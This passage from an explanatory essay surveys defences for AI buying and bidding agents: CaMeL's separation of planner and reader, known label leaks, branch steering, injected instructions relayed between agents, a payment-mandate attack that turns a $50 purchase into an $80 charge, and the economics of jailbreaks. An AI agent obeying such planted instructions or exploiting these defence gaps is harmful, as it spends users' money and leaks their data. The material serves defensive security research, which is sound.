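dollars after T customers. For a million customers and one false signal, that is $122, and each further false signal adds at most $19. If hijacked agents really refuse to buy, and don't merely cause a false record of a refusal, each refusal can cost up to another $1.

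Any pricing rule that doesn't use randomness can be made to lose an amount proportional to C. Suppose the value is either ⅓ or ⅔, and an attacker makes the first C responses the same in both cases. A price above ⅓ loses the sale if the value is ⅓, and any other price earns at least ⅓ less than the value if it is ⅔. Each of the C rounds therefore loses the seller at least ⅓ in one of the two cases, so the total loss in at least one case is C/6 or more.

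A seller that doesn't know C can't tell when to stop checking. Kalupahana and colleagues have it test the upper price at random, and less often as the evidence for the current range grows. The part of the regret that doesn't depend on C then grows with the square of log T. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) proves that a seller that doesn't know C can't avoid this squared term while keeping regret proportional to C with very high probability. The paper also extends the method to products whose value depends on d features, where the regret from false signals grows in proportion to C times d.

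These guarantees work best when false signals are rare. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), an earlier study of the problem, notes that its algorithms' regret grows in proportion to the number of customers if a fixed share of the signals is false. The $19 bound also grows this way. If an outsider controls 1% of shopping agents indefinitely, the bound allows a loss of up to 19 cents per customer. Above about 5%, the allowed loss exceeds $1 per customer, which is more than the product could be worth.

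## Enforcing limits in software and payment systems

A hijacked agent may ignore every reward and fine, but it still needs software to place a bid or move money, and that software can block forbidden actions whatever the agent's goals are. By contrast, Bergemann and colleagues represent a forbidden action by a reward of minus infinity, which deters only an agent that responds to rewards.

### How CaMeL separates orders from information

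Much of the recent work builds on CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It combines two language models with an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose the firm tells its agent to bid $6,000 on Lot 12 if it is a 2024 machine.

1. One model, the planner, sees the firm's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the item description, asks whether the machine dates from 2024, and bids $6,000 if the answer is yes.
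2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the description.
3. The other model, the reader, answers the question. It has no tools, so if the description contains an order to bid $20,000, the reader cannot carry it out.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with labels recording where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from the answer inherits the labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that allows or refuses the action after checking the labels. For example, a policy might refuse any bid whose amount came from a web page.

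The injected order has no effect because the planner fixed the amount before anyone read the description. But the description can still give a false age for the machine, and the firm will then bid $6,000 for an older one. If the firm had asked the agent to work out the bid from the description, the policy in step 5 would have blocked every bid, including good ones.

### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's design secures *control-flow integrity*. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define this to mean that only trusted information determines the program that selects and orders the agent's actions. The planner never sees outside data and the interpreter runs only the plan, so outside data cannot add a branch to the program, though it can affect which branch runs.

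The labels and policies are supposed to protect the data too, but CaMeL has no proof that they always do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks. One arises because the interpreter updates labels only for the steps a program runs. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the firm's secret limit is below $5,000. If the limit is $5,000 or more, the program skips the change and the flag stays public. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag, and the recipient learns this about the limit.

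The other leak comes from a loop that reruns the program after an error. The loop is outside the labelling system, and each run can reveal whether a policy blocked it. Ten such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 1,024 possible limits.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that labels every value, and wrote their agent's retry loop in it. They prove that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the language model. If a task requires the agent to act on outside data, the program must explicitly *endorse* that data, and the planner decides what to endorse before the agent reads any real data. Endorsing data weakens the protection against falsehoods but not the protection for secrets.

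One agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on simulated banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A defense that tracks data could stop these attacks only by blocking all such payments, because the user wanted the file to determine the payment.

### The cost in completed tasks

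A CaMeL agent follows a plan written in advance, so it cannot respond to events the planner did not foresee. If the auction page announces that Lot 12 has moved to another sale, an ordinary agent can follow it there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allows for such a move.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in October 2026 on 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to complete together. It reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no policies, which can reduce the success rate much further. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. Their own agent completed 36 with its protections on, so much of the loss seems to come from CaMeL's particular rules.

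*ToolFence* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. With the model Qwen3-max, CaMeL cut the attacks' success rate from 21.2% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 43.1%. Attacks against CaMeL still succeeded 10.4% to 35.2% of the time on three other benchmarks, which include poisoned memories, doctored tool descriptions and attacks spread over many steps. *ToolFence* presents a rival system, so its comparison is not neutral, but the results suggest that a defence that stops every attack on one benchmark may not do so on others.

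The best models may already resist the attacks in these benchmarks. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried. But they warn that this result may hold only for the attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapted to their targets beat every leading model in a large public contest. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts beat GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time.

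### Gaps between agents and branches

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group. Suppose a research agent summarises an item description and asks a bidding agent to act on the summary. The bidding agent treats the request as a trusted instruction, so an order hidden in the description can reach its planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and an instruction planted in the database made them send it to an outside address as well. They prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness if the agents can pass results to one another freely.

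Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains outside data. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by a further 3.2 percentage points.

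When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the planner cannot predict what each page will show, so it has to write many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five on AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An outsider can also exploit a legitimate branch of the plan, which the paper calls *branch steering*. For example, if the plan is to close any cookie notice that appears, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it.

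Separating the planner from the reader does little to prevent branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that these attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner. Their system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It checks requests as they leave the agent's computer, because it is impossible to tell from a click alone whether it will open a tab or transfer money. COBRA completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the version without these limits. No attack succeeded against it, but the tests counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke a limit, so they don't show whether COBRA prevents bad choices within the limits.

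*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the plan runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them against a rule, such as "the agent must never bid before the firm approves." If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and tries again. Checking in advance avoids abandoning a task halfway through, but it sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times.

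### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need a defense as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

| Design | How it works | What an outsider can still do |
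|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead it through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
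| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside data only as named variables | Falsify the variables' contents |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Use any text that remains |

OpenAI also recommends limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system limits the size of the refunds. OpenAI looks for combinations of a *source*, through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the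 user what would be sent.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that people asked to approve an agent's actions may click through the requests without reading them, which creates only the appearance of oversight. A firm that has to approve every bid also loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

### One purchase, from authorisation to settlement

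Payments are easier to restrict than most actions because an amount and a payee have a clear meaning. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's permission in signed documents called *mandates*. An open mandate sets limits on future purchases, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, lets an agent buy things while its user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version.

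Suppose a user wants one camera for no more than $50. The purchase goes through five steps.

| Step | Protection | Where an outsider can still act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts open mandates, and the user approves them on a trusted screen | A signature fixes the limits and names the agent's key | Text that the agent has read can lead it to draft looser limits |
| The agent chooses a camera, and the merchant signs the checkout | The merchant's signature fixes the order's details | False product information can steer the choice |
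| The agent signs closed mandates | A digital fingerprint ties them to that checkout | A hijacked agent can sign any purchase within the limits |
| A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate | Both check the signatures and limits | On a shared tool server, an outsider may pass for a party with more authority |
| A payment processor checks the token and settles, and receipts go out | The token must match the checkout | A marketplace's name may hide the seller responsible for the goods |

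Aviv and colleagues show how a $50 purchase can end in an $80 charge with every signature valid. One component of the user's agent compares draft mandates with the user's request, but a software update has changed its instructions so that it accepts exceptions the context seems to justify. The merchant's catalogue lists a possible need for headroom up to $80, and the merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate, which now has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom, gets no warning and approves it. The merchant charges $80, and every later check succeeds because the price is within the signed limit.

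The signatures worked, but they protected the wrong limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code on the trusted screen compare the exact maximum with the user's own limit and reject anything higher. They identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one arrangement of agents and tools. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would work on real products.

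Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, tested the rules of the payment protocols AP2, x402, MPP and ACP. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for message sequences that violate a stated property. In their model, an attacker can intercept, change and replay messages, and the agent may not do what the user wants. A typical property is that a merchant delivers a service only after receiving payment for that service.

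Of the 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. Many problems arose when steps that were valid separately combined into a result that nobody had authorised. For each violation, Jiang and colleagues added the smallest missing rule they could find and checked that the violated property then held. These problems already matter because x402 alone reported more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. But the 86 cases are not a random sample of payments, so the results do not give a failure rate.

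### Caps, delays and revocation

A spending limit is most useful when it covers the payee, the number of payments and the total, as well as the amount of each payment. A cap on each payment alone would not stop an attack like the $3 licence key, because a hundred such payments would cost $300. ACP's payment tokens specify an amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date. *ToolFence* goes further and can fix the payee and exact amount from the user's request and allow only one payment, so an injected request to pay someone else fails even if the amount is the same.

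A cap on total spending can fail if several programs check it at once. Suppose the limit is $50 and two copies of an agent each try to buy a $40 camera. If both checks happen before either payment is recorded, the total reaches $80. *ToolFence* avoids this by reserving part of the allowance before sending a payment. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place until someone confirms whether the payment succeeded.

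Revoking an agent's permission to pay stops future payments but does not recover money already paid. If a firm lets an agent spend $500 a day and notices a hijacking after three days, it can lose $1,500. If payments took four days to settle and the firm could cancel them until then, it would lose nothing. But sellers would have to wait four days to be sure of payment, and a bidder cannot use a four-day delay in an auction that closes in an hour.

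Permissions that expire quickly give an outsider less time to use them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards, but notes that this is inconvenient for recurring tasks.

### Enforced limits compared with incentives

In the second-price auction, a $6,000 bid cap restores one of the guarantees that a hijacking removes. If the firm values the item at $6,000 and software rejects every higher bid, the firm cannot lose money, whatever the agent tries to bid.

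The cap does not restore the incentive to bid well, since a hijacked agent can still bid zero. Requiring a bid of exactly $6,000 would prevent that, but it would leave the agent nothing to decide. The cap also works only because the firm knows the item's value. If the agent has to work out the value, any useful range of permitted bids will include some bad ones. An incentive can guide the agent's choice within that range without anyone specifying the right bid in advance, as long as the agent still responds to the incentive.

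Della Penna compares settlement factorization to CaMeL. Both keep untrusted text away from one critical step. In CaMeL that step is the plan, and in settlement factorization it is the verdict that sets an adviser's pay. Della Penna also calculates how much leakage the incentives can withstand, whereas control-flow integrity either holds or fails.

Limits can also create new incentives for others. A merchant that learns of a $50 ceiling may charge $50 for a camera it would have sold for $40.

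### Where to put the check

*Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, asks whether a limit should be in the same system as the action it restricts. An agent's permissions are usually stored in the software around it, while a blockchain carries out its payments. The post suggests recording the permissions on the blockchain too. It also asks whether incentive analysis should allow for agents that sometimes confidently choose the wrong action, similar to Eliaz's treatment of faulty players.

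There is a strong case for building the firm's spending cap into the auction's own program when there is more than one route to the money. If only the agent's software enforces the cap, someone who steals the key to the firm's wallet can bid $20,000 directly. If the auction's program also checks the cap, it will reject that bid. However, a public blockchain would show the cap to the seller and every rival unless the design concealed it. The auction's program also receives only the bid, so it cannot check whether the amount came from the firm or from a planted web page. A firm that wants both checks would have to track the source of data in the agent's software and enforce the spending limit where the payment happens.

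COBRA's tests suggest that sharing information between checks matters at least as much as where they are placed. In 72 of the attacks, Zingrillo and colleagues moved a forbidden operation from a web page to a direct tool call, or the reverse. These attacks all failed when the checks on both routes used the same record of limits, and all succeeded when they did not.

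## Treating the outsider as a player with costs and gains

A spending cap limits what a hijacked agent can do, regardless of who hijacked it or why. A designer who knows something about the attacker's motives can also make hijacking cost more than it earns. This requires adding the outsider to the game as a player with its own moves, costs and gains.

### The designer moves first

In *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), Garay, Katz and colleagues describe a game between a designer and an attacker. The designer publishes a *protocol*, the instructions for the participants. The attacker reads it, then decides which participants to corrupt and what to make them do. The other participants follow the protocol. Mechanism design is nearly the opposite, since every participant has its own interests and there is no attacker.

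The main application is a group that wants to calculate a result from private information without a trusted third party. Ten firms could run an auction this way and learn who won and at what price, but not the losing bids. An attacker can gain v by learning more about the bids than the result reveals, and w by changing the result. Corrupting each participant costs it c, so its expected payoff is

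v × Pr[privacy breach] + w × Pr[wrong result] − c × E[participants corrupted].

A protocol is secure in this sense if the attacker can do no better against it than against an incorruptible third party doing the same calculation. Here, that means no attack has a positive expected payoff.

Garay and colleagues prove that a secure protocol exists for any calculation by an even number of participants, n, if v is less than c × n/2. With ten firms that each cost $5,000 to corrupt, the private bids must be worth less than $25,000 to the attacker. The protocol keeps the bids private as long as the attacker controls fewer than half the firms, and it gives the right result however many the attacker controls. Corrupting four firms costs $20,000 and gains the attacker nothing. Corrupting five costs $25,000, more than the bids are worth, so the attacker does best to corrupt nobody.

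Unlike Eliaz's theorem, this one doesn't need a limit on the number of faulty players, only a price for corrupting each player. It assumes the attacker chooses its targets before the protocol starts. Another protocol withstands an attacker that chooses them during the run, provided that wrong results aren't worth too much. With ten firms, that protocol works if the two breaches are together worth less than $35,000 and a wrong result is worth less than $15,000.

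If the breaches pay too well compared with the cost of corruption, some calculations have no secure protocol. The designer can still look for the protocol that leaves the attacker the least. Suppose two firms calculate a result together, corrupting one costs $5,000 and either breach is worth $20,000. Whichever firm sees the result first could stop before the other sees it. If the order is fixed, an attacker corrupts that firm and makes $15,000. Garay and colleagues instead have the protocol draw the order at random, after the attacker has chosen its target. The attack then works half the time, and the expected profit falls to

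$20,000/2 − $5,000 = $5,000.

Attacking is still profitable, but for some calculations no protocol can reduce the profit further. *But Why Does It Work?*, by Badertscher, Garay and colleagues, later applied the same approach to Bitcoin, whose earlier security proofs had assumed that honest participants controlled most of the computing power.

### When hijacking agents pays

For AI agents, the main cost is usually developing an attack, and the gain comes from using it on many agents. An attack is profitable if

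success rate × gain per hijacked agent × number of reachable agents > cost.

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, works on 2% of agents and earns $3 (the price of the fake licence key that Zscaler found) from each one it hijacks. The attacker expects 6 cents per reachable agent, so it needs more than about 83,000 agents to make a profit. With fewer agents, it has to earn more from each hijacking.

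| Reachable agents | Gain per hijacked agent needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $250 |
| 10,000 | $25 |
| 100,000 | $2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.25 |

A small market is therefore safe from this attack unless each agent controls a fair amount of money, but a very large market may be vulnerable even if every agent has a tight spending limit.

The condition leaves out the cost of reaching each agent, which is close to zero when the attack sits on a web page. If reaching an agent cost 10 cents, the attacker would lose 4 cents on each one, and the attack would be unprofitable no matter how many agents it reached. A small charge per agent can therefore deter attacks more than a large increase in the development cost, which an attacker can always spread over more targets. The charge has to apply to each agent because an attacker can spread a flat fee in the same way. If an auction site charges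 $5 for a listing, the attack still covers the fee when more than about 83 agents read the listing.

### One attack for every copy

In the example with ten firms, the attacker pays $5,000 for each firm it corrupts. If all ten agents run on the same model, it may pay $5,000 once and reuse the attack on the rest for almost nothing. The private bids are then safe only if they are worth less than about $5,000, instead of $25,000. With 1,000 identical agents, the theorem's limit, which assumes a separate payment for each corruption, would be $2.5 million, but the real limit would still be about $5,000. Garay and colleagues' framework allows the cost to depend on which group the attacker corrupts, so it could represent this discount, but their theorems assume the same price for every participant.

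If agents are identical, an attacker can also test attacks privately on one copy before using them on the others. Suppose 2% of draft attacks work on every copy of a model and the rest work on none. An attacker who released one untested draft would have a 2% chance of success. An attacker who can rent the same model will instead test drafts until one works. At $10 a draft, testing adds about $500 to the $5,000 development cost, but the resulting attack works on every copy. The attacker then breaks even with about 1,800 agents, compared with 83,000 for an untested draft.

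An outsider may be able to reuse an injection on a product with a different name. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights and differ in their safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An order to overbid falls outside those areas, so an injection that worked on one would probably work on the other.

### What an attack costs

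Nobody seems to have published how much time or money it takes to hijack a bidding agent. The nearest measurements are of jailbreaks, and the most useful come from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of malicious requests, in every system they tested. With two leading models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one, using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours to get it from the other, which required a new technique.

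If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, that is $25 for the first model and at least $1,050 for the second. At a gain of 6 cents per reachable agent, the outsider breaks even at about 420 agents for the first model and at least 17,500 for the second. Better safeguards raised the cost substantially, but neither cost is high enough to protect a product with a million users.

The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that models with downloadable weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

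These times probably overstate how long it would take to hijack a bidding agent, because developers guard most heavily against misuse in biology and hacking. A filter for those subjects would find nothing to flag in a request to bid $7,000. In July 2026, Anthropic listed fraud, automated purchasing and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets as outside the scope of its cybersecurity filters, although other filters may cover some of these. However, an outsider has to plant text and hope that the agent obeys it, while a jailbreaker can talk to the model directly.

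Bounties also give some evidence of an outsider's costs and gains. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a set of safeguards with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams shared $55,000. That is an average of about $14,000 per winning team, and one winning team for about every 75,000 chats. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

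A bounty doesn't measure the cost of finding an attack, because it pays nothing to those who search and fail. But it can change whether using an attack is worthwhile. Someone who could sell an attack for $25,000 gives up that sum by using it, so they come out ahead only if they reach more than about 417,000 agents at 6 cents each. The bounty deters use only if the finder can't exploit the attack first and report it afterwards. It also encourages more people to search for attacks.

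The most recent figures on attempts come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In outside tests that allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 15 attempts cost nothing extra, the $5,000 attack would need about 19,600 agents instead of 6,200. OpenAI's internal tests showed a larger improvement, with the success rate per attempt falling from 3.77% to 0.21%. Those tests use the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training, so a cautious designer should rely on the outside figures.

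### Attackers who are not after money

A vandal may pay $5,000 to ruin an auction and expect no money in return. The designer could count the vandal's satisfaction as a gain and give it a dollar value, but would have little basis for choosing that value. Raising the cost still keeps out vandals, but only those who can't afford it.

Attackers who do want money create a related problem, because Garay and colleagues assume that the designer loses exactly what the attacker gains, and leave other cases for future work. Suppose an attack on one design gains the attacker $2 and costs the firm $1,000, while an attack on another gains the attacker $3 and costs the firm $10. Their criterion favours the first design, though the firm would prefer the second.

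The harm can also reach people nobody attacked. CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that the US Commerce Department then imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. A similar shutdown would stop every bidding agent that ran on the model. An outsider who wanted to disrupt a market might value such a shutdown far more than a few dollars from each agent.

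Worst-case guarantees, such as a dominant strategy or a bid cap, don't depend on the attacker's motives. But some of them depend indirectly on the attacker's costs. For example, a guarantee may hold only if an attacker can hijack at most three players out of ten, and the usual reason for believing this limit is that hijacking more would be too expensive.

### Costs that fall without warning

The effort needed to attack a model can fall sharply in a day, because once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next attacker only has to copy it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained on profit also developed their tactics without a human. The effort needed can also rise quickly. OpenAI reports that refusals in its tests of jailbreaks for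 hacking rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

An attacker's gain from a jailbreak can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks has four factors. Two concern the attacker's gain, namely how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks or targets it works on. The other two are how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

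A designer can make an attack unprofitable by fixing the weakness before the attacker recovers the cost. Suppose the $5,000 attack reaches 10,000 agents a day and earns $600 a day. It breaks even after just over eight days, so a fix within a week leaves the attacker with a loss of at least $800. But if the attack costs only $25, it breaks even in an hour. Fast repairs therefore protect best when attacks are also expensive. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said its new filter blocked that exploit more than 99% of the time, but that figure is weak evidence of how much it would cost to find the next one.

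AISI still makes a modest case for making attacks harder. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain, which gives defenders time to prepare. An auctioneer could use that time to lower spending limits or move agents onto different models, as long as it doesn't assume attacks will stay as hard as they are today.

### The next outsider

A deeper objection is that adding the attacker to the model still leaves other people outside it. Suppose the designer has made hijacking unprofitable for the attacker, but a competing auction site secretly pays the attacker $10,000 to disrupt the sale. The attack is now profitable even if it earns nothing from the agents. The designer can add the competing site as a third player, but then someone else could pay the site. An outsider could also act before the game begins by persuading the designer to publish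 a weaker protocol. Epstein and Peters resolved a similar regress, in which contracts depend on other contracts, but only for principals already in the model.

Garay and colleagues' framework guards against leaving a kind of damage off the list of breaches. If an attack has effects that the listed breaches can't reproduce, the framework treats the attack's payoff as infinite, so a protocol that allows it can't pass as secure. This doesn't help when the analysis leaves out a person who pays for damage already on the list.

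A bid cap goes further because it limits actions instead of people. It holds against the attacker, the competing site and anyone who might pay the site. The guarantee still doesn't cover someone who can rewrite the software that enforces the cap, so the regress remains. But protecting one piece of software is much easier than listing everyone who might want an auction to fail.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, since an insurer needs to know how often hijackings happen and how much they cost, but not why they happen. Suppose 100,000 firms each face a 0.2% chance of losing $4,000 in a round of auctions. If the hijackings are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $800,000, and a premium of $10 per firm raises $1 million. If all the agents run on one model and are hijacked together, the insurer pays nothing in most rounds and then owes $400 million at once. Identical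 agents therefore undermine both insurance and security based on cost, because they can all be hijacked together.

Making the model's supplier liable for part of the loss may help, because the supplier can repair every copy at once, while each firm can protect only its own agent. But compensation gives a firm that regrets an honest purchase a reason to claim that someone hijacked its agent, and it gives an insured firm less reason to protect its agent. The designer of the compensation scheme therefore has to model those firms' incentives too.

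A limited model can still be useful. The profit condition shows that a charge per agent deters attacks that a high development cost doesn't, and a designer can use that result without knowing every possible attacker. The model can also help a designer decide when to stop adding players. If attackers outside the model would cost a firm $4,000 once in every 10,000 auctions, leaving them out costs an average of 40 cents per auction, and a defence that costs $1 per auction isn't worth buying. The frequency has to be a guess for attackers nobody has thought of, but the size of the loss doesn't, because a cap on the firm's bids can limit it whoever attacks.
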